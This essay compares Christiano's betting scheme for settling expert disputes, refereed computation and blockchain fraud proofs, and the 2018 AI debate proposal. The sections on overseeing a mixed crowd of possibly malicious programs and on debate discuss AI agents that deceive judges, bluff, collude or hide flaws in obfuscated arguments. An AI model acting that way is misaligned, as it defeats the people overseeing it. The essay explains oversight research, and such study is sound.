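Alice has made no mistakes in any of these cases. If she staked the limit of 1/√*N*, she would have nearly a one-in-three chance of losing her influence before the end, so the limit is better read as an upper bound than as a sensible stake. The risk would be even greater if the 400 points were the whole pool and Bob held half of them.

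The calculation is rough in other ways. It counts all 100 bets as if they paid out, although nobody wins points from a dispute that Judy doesn't hear, and so it exaggerates the role of luck. It also leaves out the points she keeps when she does hear a dispute, which understates the bettors' losses.

Smaller stakes protect Alice but reduce how much time Judy can save. Christiano treats the total stakes as the time needed to evaluate every claim, and the initial pool as the time Judy spends. Alice's 400 points support 4,000 minutes' worth of claims when she bets at the limit, a tenfold saving. With stakes of ten points, the saving is only a factor of 2.5. He expects the saving to grow exponentially if each claim has its own recursive argument. If every level saved a factor of ten and the savings multiplied, three levels would save a factor of a thousand.

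### Settling without the judge

Judy's fee gives Alice and Bob a reason to resolve a dispute before it reaches her. In Christiano's example, each thinks they have a 60% chance of winning. If they bring the dispute to Judy, both get poor odds and she keeps the value of their disagreement. Christiano's alternative is for them to talk it out.

With a prize of $250 and even chances, Alice and Bob lose $25 each on average, or $50 between them. They would do better to pay an economist $20, or $10 each, to answer the question they disagree on, if the answer brought their odds together. Judy would then have the improved odds without spending any time. They could also do more research or give Judy a few points for her opinion on one key issue. Christiano even suggests that they talk to Judy's friends, who may know nothing about wages but may know what sort of argument she finds convincing, which is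 useful because the bet is on what she will conclude.

Someone watching can see that the two are wasting money, since they can't both have a 60% chance. This is harder for Alice to see. If she is sure of her 60%, she expects to break even by paying $150 for a prize of $250, and she thinks only Bob is making a mistake. She has a reason to talk if she takes Bob's confidence as a sign that she may have misjudged her chances.

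An opponent's offer to bet can have a large effect on a confident person. The user lionhearted imagined being 99% sure of something and being offered a bet on it at 80:1, risking $80 to win $1. The bet breaks even at a probability of about 98.8%, so it looks good. But lionhearted would hesitate, because a thoughtful person willing to bet on the other side has probably noticed something. If that raises the chance of an error to one in 50, the bettor is only 98% sure and should expect to lose about 62 cents for every dollar they hope to win.

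This caution can bring two arguers' odds closer together, so that Judy doesn't have to hear the dispute. It can also keep someone who is right from betting as much as their evidence justifies. And since neither arguer wants to give points to Judy, they may be tempted to agree on something false.

### Counting the trees in North America

Christiano illustrates the whole scheme with his tree-counting example. He starts with the easiest case, in which the two experts know all the relevant facts and one of them wants to mislead Judy.

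Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 600 billion trees, as Alice says, and Bob claims 500 billion. Bob's figures for Canada, Mexico and the United States have to add up to his total, so at least one of them must be too low. If he gives the right numbers for Canada and Mexico, he has to understate the number in the United States by 100 billion. Alice objects to that figure, and they divide the country at the Mississippi. They keep dividing the area they disagree about until they reach a hill where someone can count the trees.

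| Area | Alice's figure | Bob's figure |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 600 billion | 500 billion |
| United States | 230 billion | 130 billion |
| East of the Mississippi | 140 billion | 40 billion |
| One hill | 700 | 200 |

Bob might try to hide the error by spreading it over the whole continent. He has left out a sixth of the trees, so if he understates some areas by less than a sixth, he has to understate others by more. Alice can always choose an area where his figure is at least a sixth too low. If that area is a hill with 600 trees, he has claimed 500 or fewer, and a count would show he was wrong.

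Judy may never have to send anyone to count trees on the hill. Bob knows the facts and can foresee that the count would go against him, so he shouldn't be willing to bet much on his lie at any stage. If he backs down when they compare figures for the United States, Judy gets the right answer without a hearing.

This depends on Alice and Bob both knowing the number of trees on every hill. Real experts have different information, and Christiano doubts that geography would usually be the best way to break down their disagreement. Experts might combine estimates from different methods, or approximate the number of each type of tree on each type of land. Alice might rely on satellite images that miss small trees under the canopy, while Bob extrapolates from surveys of a few thousand plots. Neither is lying, and there may be no hill where counting the trees would settle whose total is right.

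If they can reach a reasoned consensus on an estimate, Judy uses it. If they can't, they argue about it as before, but the person with the better estimate is now very likely to win rather than certain to. Judy may have to hear several disputes, such as how many trees the images miss and whether the survey plots are typical, and then consider all the answers together. An honest expert who wins nine hearings out of ten needs enough points to absorb some bad rulings.

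One dispute can also affect several others. Alice and Bob may disagree about how tall a plant must be to count as a tree, and the answer will affect their estimates for all three countries. Judy can settle the question once and use her ruling for each country. Christiano therefore notes that arguments and sub-arguments need not form a tree diagram, in which each claim belongs to only one larger claim.

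### Estimating how long a hearing will take

Judy has to know how long a dispute will take before she can tell whether the stakes are high enough. Christiano suggests that she could guess, or that Alice and Bob could bet on how long she will need to reach a conclusion. They could also include effort in their original bets, by betting that Judy will agree with them after spending a certain amount of it. He says he doesn't know which method would work best.

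Each method has a drawback. Judy lacks the background to guess the length of a hearing well, particularly when the subject is harder than it looks. If she expects a hearing to take 30 minutes and it takes 90, she has collected 30 points for 90 minutes of work, and her limit on the total time no longer holds. Bets on the length give experts a reason to predict it accurately, but someone who has bet on a long hearing also has a reason to talk slowly. A bet on what Judy will believe after an hour avoids an open-ended hearing, though an hour may favour whichever side has the simpler story.

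The estimate should leave out the time Judy spends on smaller disputes within the hearing, because she charges for those separately. A hearing on the minimum wage might take 20 minutes itself and depend on three smaller disputes that take 30 minutes each. Alice and Bob need to offer Judy a profit of only 20 points for the main hearing. They may spend another 90 points on the smaller disputes, or none if their odds on all three converge.

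Christiano expected the scheme to work best when Alice and Bob often argue about similar topics. He gave no reason, but with repeated arguments Judy would become quicker at judging the subject and the arguers would learn what persuades her. Luck would also matter less over a long series of bets. He thought the proposal was simple enough to put into practice, so that people would eventually "see how it works and why it fails". When he reposted the essay in 2020, he still found it very interesting and said he was excited about people exploring better ways to resolve arguments.

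### Overseeing intelligent machines

Christiano designed the scheme for intelligent machines, whose disagreements might be far more complicated than any two human experts would bring to Judy. In *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, an essay on Arbital from his AI control blog, he describes how a person might use it. He imagines having ten programs, each as capable as a human. One or two are probably benevolent and the rest may be malicious, but he doesn't know which are which.

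Each program starts with a budget of points and runs slowly unless it spends some of them on more computing power. A program can propose an action, such as an instruction for a robot or a message to the user, and claim that the user would approve of it. It also estimates how much the user would pay for the time it spent thinking. Any other program can challenge the action or the price. A successful challenge blocks the action and earns the challenger points at the proposer's expense. Otherwise, the action goes ahead and the proposer earns points.

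The user has to judge these challenges while spending almost no time on them, even though they could be extremely frequent and complicated. Christiano therefore suggests that the programs bet points on what the user would believe after hearing their arguments, and that the user concentrate on claims where the programs disagree significantly. He guesses that the scheme would work if and only if the arguments worked. In that case, malicious programs that tried to interfere would probably lose points to the helpful ones.

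The programs don't vote, so eight malicious ones can't outvote two helpful ones. A single helpful program can challenge a bad action if it has enough points, and it can point out a flaw in the rules and recommend a change. Points stay useful after an argument ends, because a program can spend them on computing power. That gives it a better reason to avoid reckless bets than Alice would have with her last 100 points. But a helpful program that loses its points through bad luck or bad rulings can no longer protect the user.

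Christiano thought a good system of arguments might let the user identify the helpful programs and discard the rest. But he warned that perhaps none of the programs would want to help reliably in every situation, and the user would still want useful work from them in the meantime. He also hoped that a method for getting helpful behaviour out of a mixed group could become one part of building helpful systems in the first place. He thought collusion would become a significant concern if the programs cared only about collecting points.

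Christiano wanted to learn from human experts whether people can judge such arguments at all. In Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, another essay from the blog, he describes experts who don't care about the user or the truth. The user has little time or background and can control only how the experts are rewarded for their answers. For example, the user might ask one physicist for a prediction, ask another to argue against it, and reward whoever is more persuasive.

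To test a method, he would have a few experts and a judge who doesn't understand their subject spend perhaps two to eight hours on a difficult question. Researchers could compare the judge's answer with the experts' answers or, where possible, with the known truth. The experts could play for imaginary money, since he thought it more important that they try in good faith to win. They could also face several judges in turn and then work together on better strategies, which would make them more likely to find any weakness in the method. He was very interested in testing a mechanism of his own, probably the betting scheme, and expected it to change a great deal in practice, but neither essay reports a trial.

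Even a successful trial with people would leave some doubt about machines. Christiano pointed out that human experts may follow the normal rules of polite discussion when breaking them would help them win, or may be bad at deception. An AI system might also reach good conclusions that it can't explain. He worried more about machines that think in unfamiliar ways than about machines that are much more capable than their users. An expert with plenty of time has a large advantage over a layperson in a hurry, so a trial with people could test whether a judge can cope with a gap in ability, but it would be a weaker test of whether she could follow a mind quite unlike her own.

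## Refereed computation: deposits and a check of the first disputed step

Christiano's tree counters can narrow their dispute to one hill only if both have a figure for every hill. Running a computer program produces such intermediate results automatically. The program starts in a known state, each instruction turns one state into the next, and anyone who runs it properly gets the same sequence of states. Suppose Judy has only a phone and needs the result of a program that runs for a million steps. She pays Alice and Bob, who own large servers, to run it, and they report different answers.

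The method of Canetti and colleagues needs only one honest server and takes less computing than the alternatives. If Judy hired more servers and went with the majority, most of them might be wrong. She could rerun the program herself only if she had a machine powerful enough to do without Alice and Bob in the first place. Canetti and colleagues tried their prototype, Quin, on live cloud servers and published a journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation*, in 2013.

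As Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verde*, at least one server must have made a mistake at the first step where the two runs differ, and Judy can find out which by running only that step.

### Committing to every intermediate state

A program's state at any moment includes everything in its memory, which can take up gigabytes. Alice can't send Judy a million of these states, so she sends a short hash of each. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string, often 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that produce the same string. So once Alice has sent the hash of a state, she can't later pass off a different state as the original.

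If Alice hashed the whole memory at once, Judy would need all of it to check one number. Alice therefore builds a hash tree, or Merkle tree. She hashes each memory cell, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. At first she sends only the root.

If Judy later asks what a cell contains, Alice sends its contents and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. Judy recomputes the hashes up to the root and compares the result with the root Alice sent earlier. If Alice had changed a 7 in that cell to an 8, the two would not match. A memory of about a million cells needs 20 levels, so the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes.

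### A million steps in twenty rounds

Alice and Bob agree on the starting state but not on the state after step 1,000,000. Judy narrows the dispute by bisection. She asks each for the root after step 500,000. If the roots match, the disagreement arises in the second half of the run. If they differ, it arises in the first half. Either way, the remaining interval is half as long, and Alice and Bob agree at its start and disagree at its end, so Judy can halve it again.

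Suppose the two runs part at step 637,214. The first four rounds go like this:

| Round | Judy asks for the root after step | Do the roots match? | Steps still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Yes | 500,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | No | 250,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Yes | 125,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | No | 62,500 |

After ten rounds, fewer than a thousand steps are left, and after twenty only one is, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Judy then gets the instruction at step 637,214 and the few memory cells it uses, with proofs that they belong to the state both sides accept. She runs the instruction, computes the new root, and sees whose root is wrong. A program of a billion steps would take only ten more rounds.

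Suppose Alice is honest and Bob is lying. Every root Alice sends is correct, so Bob's root is also correct whenever it matches hers. The search therefore ends at a step where Bob's state is correct before the step and false after it. Bob might return to the correct states for a while to mislead Judy, so she might not find his first false step, but any false step is enough to convict him.

If both are lying, Judy still catches at least one of them but may accept the other's wrong answer. Arun and colleagues generalize this to *k* dishonest servers that give *k* different answers. The referee exposes *k* − 1 of them and accepts the last one's answer.

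Judy settles the dispute with her own check, so she doesn't need odds. There must be a definite procedure for her to check, such as this program or the prime-counting example in the 2018 debate paper.

### Adding deposits

In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) doubted that strangers on the internet could count on an honest server. They thought a large public system most likely has no one who loyally donates computing time to check other people's work. They instead designed their system, TrueBit, on the assumption that everyone tries to make a profit.

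TrueBit's referee is Ethereum, a blockchain, or public ledger that many computers maintain together. These computers all repeat the same calculations, so people can trust the results, but the network can process no more than a typical smartphone. Teutsch and Reitwießner wanted Ethereum to settle disputes about much larger calculations. They credit the narrowing game to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, and say they later discovered it independently.

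Each round on a blockchain takes time, so TrueBit's solver can post more than one intermediate state per round. If he posts *c* of them, a program of *t* steps takes log *t* / log *c* rounds. For a million steps, posting ten states per round reduces the twenty rounds to six and requires recording 60 roots, while posting a hundred reduces them to three but requires 300 roots. Anyone who misses a deadline loses, so a liar can't avoid losing by refusing to answer.

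A customer posts a task and a reward, and a lottery picks the solver. Both the solver and anyone who wants to challenge him must put down a deposit. If the challenge fails, half of the challenger's deposit goes to the solver and half to a common fund. If it succeeds, the solver loses his deposit, and at most half of it goes to the successful challengers. The customer gets a refund.

Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues use a similar rule in *Arbitrum* (2018). The creator of a program names several managers to monitor it. If they all sign a result, the referee accepts it without running anything. A manager can also act alone by posting a result with a deposit. If another manager puts down a deposit and challenges it, the first repeatedly splits the calculation in half and the challenger chooses which half to dispute, until one instruction remains. The winner recovers their deposit and takes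 half of the loser's, and the referee gets the rest.

Giving the referee a share of the loser's deposit makes it costly for Bob to play both sides. If the winner took the whole deposit, Bob could post a false result and challenge it under another name, and he would only be moving money between his own accounts. With deposits of $1,000, Arbitrum's rule costs him $500. Kalodner and colleagues also don't accept a challenged result even when its author wins. The author has to post it again, so a dishonest manager can delay the program but loses money each time. Without this rule, Bob could get a false result through by deliberately losing the challenge.

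### What a deposit does

The deposits pay for the referee's work, much as Judy's profit pays for a hearing in Christiano's scheme. They also deter false claims. Suppose Bob gains *G* if his false claim stands and loses a deposit *D* if he is caught, which happens with probability *c*. He gains (1 − *c*)*G* − *cD* on average, so cheating is profitable only if *c* is less than *G*/(*G* + *D*). If the false claim is worth $1,000 and the deposit is $9,000, a 10% chance of being caught removes the profit. If the claim is worth $10 billion and the deposit is $1 million, the chance has to be above 99.99%.

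The right deposit size also depends on what Bob can gain elsewhere. Teutsch and Reitwießner imagine someone who will lose 1,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, when TrueBit delivers a result. If the deposit is only 10 ether, that person might volunteer as the solver and give a bogus answer just to delay it. TrueBit can't detect such outside interests, so it leaves the customer to set a suitable minimum deposit.

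Judy can't tell from a deposit how likely a challenger thinks they are to win. Under Arbitrum's rule, a challenger risks $1,000 to gain $500, so they break even with a two-thirds chance of winning. A challenger who is 70% sure and one who is 99.9% sure would post the same amount on the same terms. Christiano's arguers reveal more about their confidence because each can choose their own odds.

### Many opponents and a one-week clock

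One honest person may have to face hundreds of dishonest opponents, each with a separate false claim. Even if she would win every dispute, she may not have enough money for all the deposits. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) proposes to pay her winnings from one round in time to fund her deposits in the next, so she can take on about twice as many opponents each round. Starting with one, she could deal with 1,000 opponents in ten rounds without putting up more of her own money.

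*BATTLE for Bitcoin* lists BoLD, Arbitrum's later dispute protocol, among recent work on this problem. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), BoLD went live on Ethereum on 12 February 2025. By then Arbitrum had become a rollup, a system that processes transactions elsewhere and reports the results to Ethereum. An attacker who got a false report confirmed might be able to steal about $10 billion.

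BoLD allows one week for challenges, or about 50,000 Ethereum blocks, though an honest party needs at most about 60 moves. The long period protects her if the network is congested or someone tries to keep her moves out of the ledger. Teutsch and Reitwießner had assumed that nobody would censor individual moves. The delay applies even when nobody disputes the result, which is a serious drawback for anyone who needs an answer quickly.

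### Paying people to check when nobody cheats

If deposits deter everyone from cheating, checkers spend money on computing and never find an error. People who care only about profit will stop checking, and then cheating becomes profitable again. This problem is called the Verifier's Dilemma. Teutsch and Reitwießner attribute a July 2015 split in the Bitcoin network to it.

Teutsch and Reitwießner consider two simple ways to get people to check the work. If TrueBit pays checkers for checking, they can collect the money without looking at the work. If it pays them only for finding errors, they have no reason to look when they expect none. Teutsch and Reitwießner therefore have TrueBit plant errors on purpose.

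The solver prepares a correct answer and a wrong one and commits to hashes of both. A random draw then determines which one he submits, and about once in a thousand tasks it is the wrong one. The draw combines a secret that the solver fixed beforehand with a value from the next Ethereum block, so he can't predict the result before he commits, and the checkers can't see it until they have decided whether to challenge. Anyone who reports a planted error wins a jackpot, and the customer still receives the correct answer.

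If checking a task costs $2, the jackpot must be at least $2,000, because a checker will find a planted error only once in a thousand tasks. Customers fund the jackpots through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500% to 5,000% of the task's cost, so a $2 calculation would carry a tax of $10 to $100. They expect to need experiments to find the best rate, since people may demand extra pay for work with such irregular rewards.

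The jackpot must not reward someone for pretending to be several checkers. If *k* checkers report the same planted error, each gets the jackpot divided by 2 to the power *k* − 1. With a $2,000 jackpot, one checker gets $2,000, two get $1,000 each, and three get $500 each. A lone checker who pretends to be two people still collects $2,000 in total, and one who pretends to be three collects only $1,500.

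Kalodner and colleagues show that this works for a single task but can fail when the same people meet repeatedly. In their example, checking costs 1 and two checkers would receive 1.125 each, but a third checker would reduce the reward to about 0.56 each. If Bob checks every task once and reports under two names, he collects 2.25 for a cost of 1. Alice would be the third name and would lose money, so she stays out.

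Bob would earn the same on any one task by using a single name, but he keeps the second so that Alice won't see room for another checker and join in. Customers think they have two independent checkers when they have only one, who may be dishonest. Kalodner and colleagues prove that every reward rule of this type allows an outcome with only one real checker. They don't prove that it will happen, but they think the possible defences may be impractical.

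Arbitrum relies on people who have their own reasons to check. Someone with money in a program can serve as a manager or appoint one they trust, and Kalodner and colleagues expected companies to offer this service and stake their reputations on it. The scheme again assumes one honest party, although customers now have some say over who that party is. This arrangement does not protect people who later depend on a result but had no part in choosing the managers.

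*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) instead has several solvers do each task and prove they did it separately. Each solver mixes a secret into a hash tree of the program's states, then reveals a randomly chosen part of the tree. A solver who copied someone else's answer wouldn't have the states needed to build the tree. This replaces the planted errors and jackpots, but the customer pays for the same work more than once.

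### Checking the work of neural networks

Training a neural network is also a long series of steps, so a customer who rents computing power can use the same method to check that a company trained the model as promised. Arun and colleagues built Verde to do this. The referee finds the training step where two servers' results first differ, then the first operation within that step where they differ, such as a matrix multiplication. Checking one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

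The servers can't commit to every step as they go, because hashing the state of an eight-billion-parameter model takes about 15 seconds. Instead, they save perhaps 20 checkpoints over the run. If their results differ, they rerun only the interval in which they diverged and save 20 more checkpoints within it, and so on down to a single step. In total, they repeat 1/20 + 1/400 + ... of the work, or just over 5%. With 100 checkpoints they repeat only about 1%, but they store a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

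Honest servers must also produce exactly the same numbers, but graphics processors (GPUs) often don't. They round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00, and adding 0.004 again still leaves 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. Two honest servers could therefore enter a dispute, and one could lose its deposit.

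Verde includes a library called RepOps that fixes the order of the operations. This makes the calculation slower, and the customer also has to pay two servers. The last column of the table combines these two effects.

| Task and GPU | Extra time with RepOps | Total computing, compared with one ordinary run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, inference, A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 3.2 times |
| Llama-1B, training, A100 (40 GB) | 67% | 3.3 times |
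| Llama-1B, training, T4 (16 GB) | 374% | 9.5 times |
| Llama-8B, inference, A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 4.0 times |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning, A100 (80 GB) | 126% | 4.5 times |

Arun and colleagues compare this with cryptographic proofs of correct computation, which require at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. But they ran their tests only on single GPUs, and developers train large models on many at once. They also leave the incentives to future work, which they suggest could follow BoLD.

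In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) accept small differences instead of eliminating them. They measure how much each operation's results normally vary between GPUs, and a challenger can object only to a larger difference. The dispute then narrows to one operation, as in Verde. On the language model Qwen3-8B, the system adds 0.3% to the response time when nobody objects. This figure doesn't include the work of a checker, who still has to rerun the model.

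The tolerance for rounding error gives a cheater some room. At the last operation, the referee can use a mathematical limit on that error, which takes little computation to check but is loose. When Yao and colleagues attacked their own system, up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B succeeded against this limit alone. None succeeded against the measured tolerances, which are 100 to 1,000 times tighter for such models. But enforcing the measured tolerances requires a vote by a small committee with an honest majority, so one honest party is no longer enough to guarantee the customer a correct result.

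It is hard to tell how well such systems work in ordinary use. *Fortytwo* (2025) describes a commercial service, run by ORA Protocol, that uses deposits and challenges to check the output of AI models, and credits it with millions of answers and no successful attacks. That record would look the same whether deposits had deterred every cheater or nobody had checked closely enough to notice one. Planted errors could help distinguish these explanations. If checkers reported 950 out of 1,000 planted errors, an operator could estimate that someone checks about 95% of the answers, even if nobody had ever cheated.

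## The 2018 debate paper: narrowing without wagers, and where it came from

A referee can rerun one step of a computer program, but no program works out where someone should go on holiday or whether a higher minimum wage is good policy. Irving and colleagues wanted AI systems to answer such questions, including ones too hard for any human. They replaced the referee with a human judge, and the bets and deposits with a reward that the AI systems receive during training.

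Irving and colleagues began with the problem of how people can train machines on tasks that are hard to judge. People can teach some tasks by demonstrating them. They can't demonstrate a backflip for a robot with an unusual body, but they can watch its attempts and pick the better one. With harder tasks, they may be unable to do even that, because an answer can look good and have a flaw they would never notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might be flawed too, and so might a criticism of that criticism. Irving and colleagues therefore let the exchange continue until a human has enough information to decide.

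### The rules and the central claim

Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

The agents choose what to argue for, and they may even give the same answer. No agent has to lie, unlike in a debating club, where somebody has to defend the weaker side. Irving and colleagues hope that both agents will find the truth easiest to defend. Their hope rests on what they call the central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

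If it is true, each agent does best by telling the truth convincingly and looking for details the other has missed. Training also has to reach that strategy and stay there. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both agents become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei built a website where people could try the game with a photograph of a cat or a dog. Two debaters see the photograph and the judge doesn't, but each debater can reveal one pixel to the judge. Suppose Alice truthfully says it shows a cat and marks a small rectangle centred on the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims it is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. Bob has to make each new lie fit the rest of the picture, while Alice only has to describe what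 she sees. Eventually their disagreement narrows to a single pixel, which Alice reveals.

Alice can often win without revealing her pixel. If she states a pixel's colour and Bob knows she is wrong, he can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't reveal it, he concedes that she is right. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in informal games between people who knew how to play. They left a formal experiment for later and acknowledged that someone could accept the result for cats and dogs but still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions.

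In Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving describes a debate between two people who knew quantum computing, in front of a judge who didn't. The question was whether quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. He explains that an honest debater could refute a liar's false definition by pointing to Wikipedia. If the liar claims that quantum computers can solve all these problems, the honest debater can ask for the algorithm. No such algorithm is known, so the liar has to make one up, and the honest debater can look for the step that fails, perhaps reducing it to some algebra the judge can check.

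The honest debater still has to find that step. This may be impossible if the liar has produced an obfuscated argument, which is a long false argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

### Why one line of argument can stand for the rest

Irving and colleagues illustrate a debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the judge can't go to Bali because the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about Bali's beaches, Alaska's summers or the attractions of Hawaii, although a full comparison would include them.

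Suppose a debate lasts six turns and an agent has ten possible statements at each turn. There are a million possible debates, and the judge hears one. She can learn about the others from it because each agent chose its statements with the alternatives in mind. If Bob's best reply to Alaska loses, his other replies would have lost too, and the same applies to Alice's choices. Similarly, an amateur who watches two Go professionals play can count the score at the end and learn something about the opening move without understanding why it was good.

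According to the notes to an interview with Christiano by 80,000 Hours (2018), if one AI system can attack another's ideas however it likes and the defence always succeeds, then presumably every other attack would also have failed. The notes add that this doesn't show the ideas were right, because nobody knows whether honesty is the best strategy in a debate.

The inference also depends on Bob being good at the game. If he has never heard of expedited passports, Alice will win with a bad argument. Irving and colleagues therefore have the two agents share one set of network weights, so neither is much stronger than the other.

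An agent that changes its line of argument loses. If Alice answered "Bali" with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", Bob should win, because he has shown that Alaska wasn't the best choice. This rule would be harsh on a person who had learned something from the conversation, but trained agents are supposed to open with their best answer. If Alice could start again whenever she was losing, the judge might have to hear the whole tree of arguments after all.

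### Counting primes with one test

Irving and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the agents count prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven.

Alice has to say how many are below 8 and how many are from 8 to 15. The two figures must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. She says four and three, and Bob points out that the second is false. Alice then splits the range from 8 to 15 in half and gives a figure for each part, and they continue until one number is left.

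| Range in dispute | Actual number of primes | Alice's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 and 15 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 |

The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules for Bob. Alice could have wrongly counted a different number as prime, such as 9, but Bob would have narrowed the search to that number instead. If she had said six, Bob could not have won, because whichever half he called false, her count for it would have been right, and the search would have ended at a number she had classified correctly.

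The judge has checked only four sums and tested one number. For all the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰ of them, she would need a hundred rounds but still only one test. Counting the primes in that range directly would take roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a million billion, by the best method that Irving and colleagues cite.

Only Alice gives counts, and Bob tells the judge which of them to check. By contrast, Christiano's tree counters each had a figure for every area, and in refereed computation both servers report the state at each midpoint.

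### What a judge could decide in principle

To find out how far this method could extend a judge's abilities, Irving and colleagues replace the human with a computer program whose running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The agents have unlimited computing power.

Without agents, the program can answer only questions it can work out itself. With one agent, it can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check. It might be unable to find a seating plan that keeps hundreds of feuding guests apart, but it can check a plan that Alice proposes. With two agents, it can settle whether any proposal survives every possible objection. Further rounds let one agent answer each objection and the other object to each answer.

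If the number of rounds can also grow as a fixed power of the question's length, the program can settle every question in a class called PSPACE. These are the questions a computer could answer with modest memory and unlimited time. They include the prime-counting problem and perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

The halving trick helps explain why memory is the limit. A computer with 100 bits of memory can be in at most 2¹⁰⁰ states, so if it finishes at all, it does so within that many steps. Halving the disputed steps each round, as in refereed computation, leaves one step after a hundred rounds, and the judge can check that step. Unlike in refereed computation, nobody could actually run the program for that long. The agents know its states only because the theory assumes they have unlimited computing power.

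The result therefore shows that a judge with limited time can still decide questions she could not answer or check alone. It doesn't show that a human could do the same, because it assumes a judge who never makes mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

### Naming the first flaw

A judge who knows no category theory can't check a long proof about it, but she may be able to check one inference. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof of several thousand pages. Alice says the proof is wrong and that its first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob answers that the lemma follows from Theorem 14.2 and Definition 17.6.

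Alice can't now say that Theorem 14.2 is wrong too, because it comes earlier in the proof, and by calling the lemma the first mistake she accepted everything before it. She can dispute only whether the lemma follows. Without this rule, she could reject one statement after another until the debate reached its limit. In refereed computation, the state that both servers accept before the disputed step serves the same purpose.

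The judge may still not know what the words mean. In the paper's example, the agents accept three statements about functors, a concept from category theory, and Alice denies a fourth. The argument has the same form if we use nonsense words: the wug is the dax of a blicket, there is only one blicket, and each blicket has only one dax, so there is only one wug. A judge can see that the conclusion follows without knowing what any of these things are.

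Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy. People may be bad at checking statements full of unfamiliar words, and one agent might hide a flaw that the other fails to notice. A debate might also contain a hundred statements when the judge can keep only three in mind at a time. Three is still enough in theory, just as an amateur can check a game of Go move by move and look at the final score, but a human judge might make more mistakes.

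### From stakes to a training reward

In the 2014 scheme, Alice loses money or attention points when Judy rules against her. In the 2018 game she loses a training reward, and the training algorithm makes her less likely to argue that way again. She has no budget of points, so a run of bad luck doesn't remove her from later disputes and a rich opponent can't outbid her.

But the reward depends only on who wins, so an agent that is already losing risks nothing by bluffing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice will certainly lose if she argues honestly, while a bluff would win one time in five. She should bluff. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could instead give Alice a score between −1 and 1 and give Bob the opposite score. If Alice would score −0.1 by replying honestly, and a bluff would score 0.5 when it worked and −0.8 when it didn't, bluffing would score −0.54 on average.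 She would do better to stay honest and lose narrowly. In Christiano's scheme, an arguer can limit a loss by staking less, but here the judge has to decide how large the loss is.

The two proposals also differ in where honesty comes from. The 2014 betting scheme needs an expert who already argues for the truth, and Christiano agreed with a critic that such an expert is less likely to be present when there are more possible answers than experts. With a hundred possible vacation destinations and two experts, neither may have any reason to defend the best one. In debate, Bob can name any destination, and he earns a reward if it is better than Alice's. If the central claim holds, training should therefore produce an honest party.

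### Settlement, hearings and the judge's time

Christiano's arguers can settle a dispute before it reaches Judy if their odds converge or one of them refuses to bet. In debate, an agent resigns when it doesn't believe another statement could change the judge's mind. Like a bet on the verdict, resignation depends on a forecast of what the judge will think, but the agent doesn't have to give that forecast as a number.

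Irving and colleagues leave it to the agents to stop the debate, because the agents know what else there is to say. The judge might feel ready to decide too soon. After hearing "Bali", she might be sure that Bali was best because she had forgotten about her passport, then be equally sure of Alaska once an agent mentioned it.

In the 2014 scheme, Judy's fee gives Alice and Bob a shared reason to settle, even on something false. Debate has no fee, and whatever one agent loses the other gains, so they can't both benefit by keeping a dispute from the judge.

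When Alice and Bob bet on parts of an argument, Judy may hear several disputes and collect odds on others, and she has to combine the results, but the judge in the 2018 paper hears only a single path through the argument. Bob can win there by exposing a flaw in one of Alice's arguments and ignoring the rest, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for leaving an argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues recognize that people may find this hard to accept. If Bob makes one moving argument and one dull one, and Alice shows that the dull one was misleading, the judge may still want to believe the moving one.

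Judy also has to estimate a hearing's length to set its price. The 2018 game has a fixed length, which avoids that problem but leaves some questions unresolved. The judge can therefore reward an agent for admitting ignorance if it successfully argues that the admission is justified. Suppose Alice says a board game will last too long to resolve within a 100-move debate. The agents play the 100 moves, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins in time, Alice was wrong. The judge has to be careful about how much ignorance she accepts, because debate is useless if agents can win every time by saying that nobody can know the answer.

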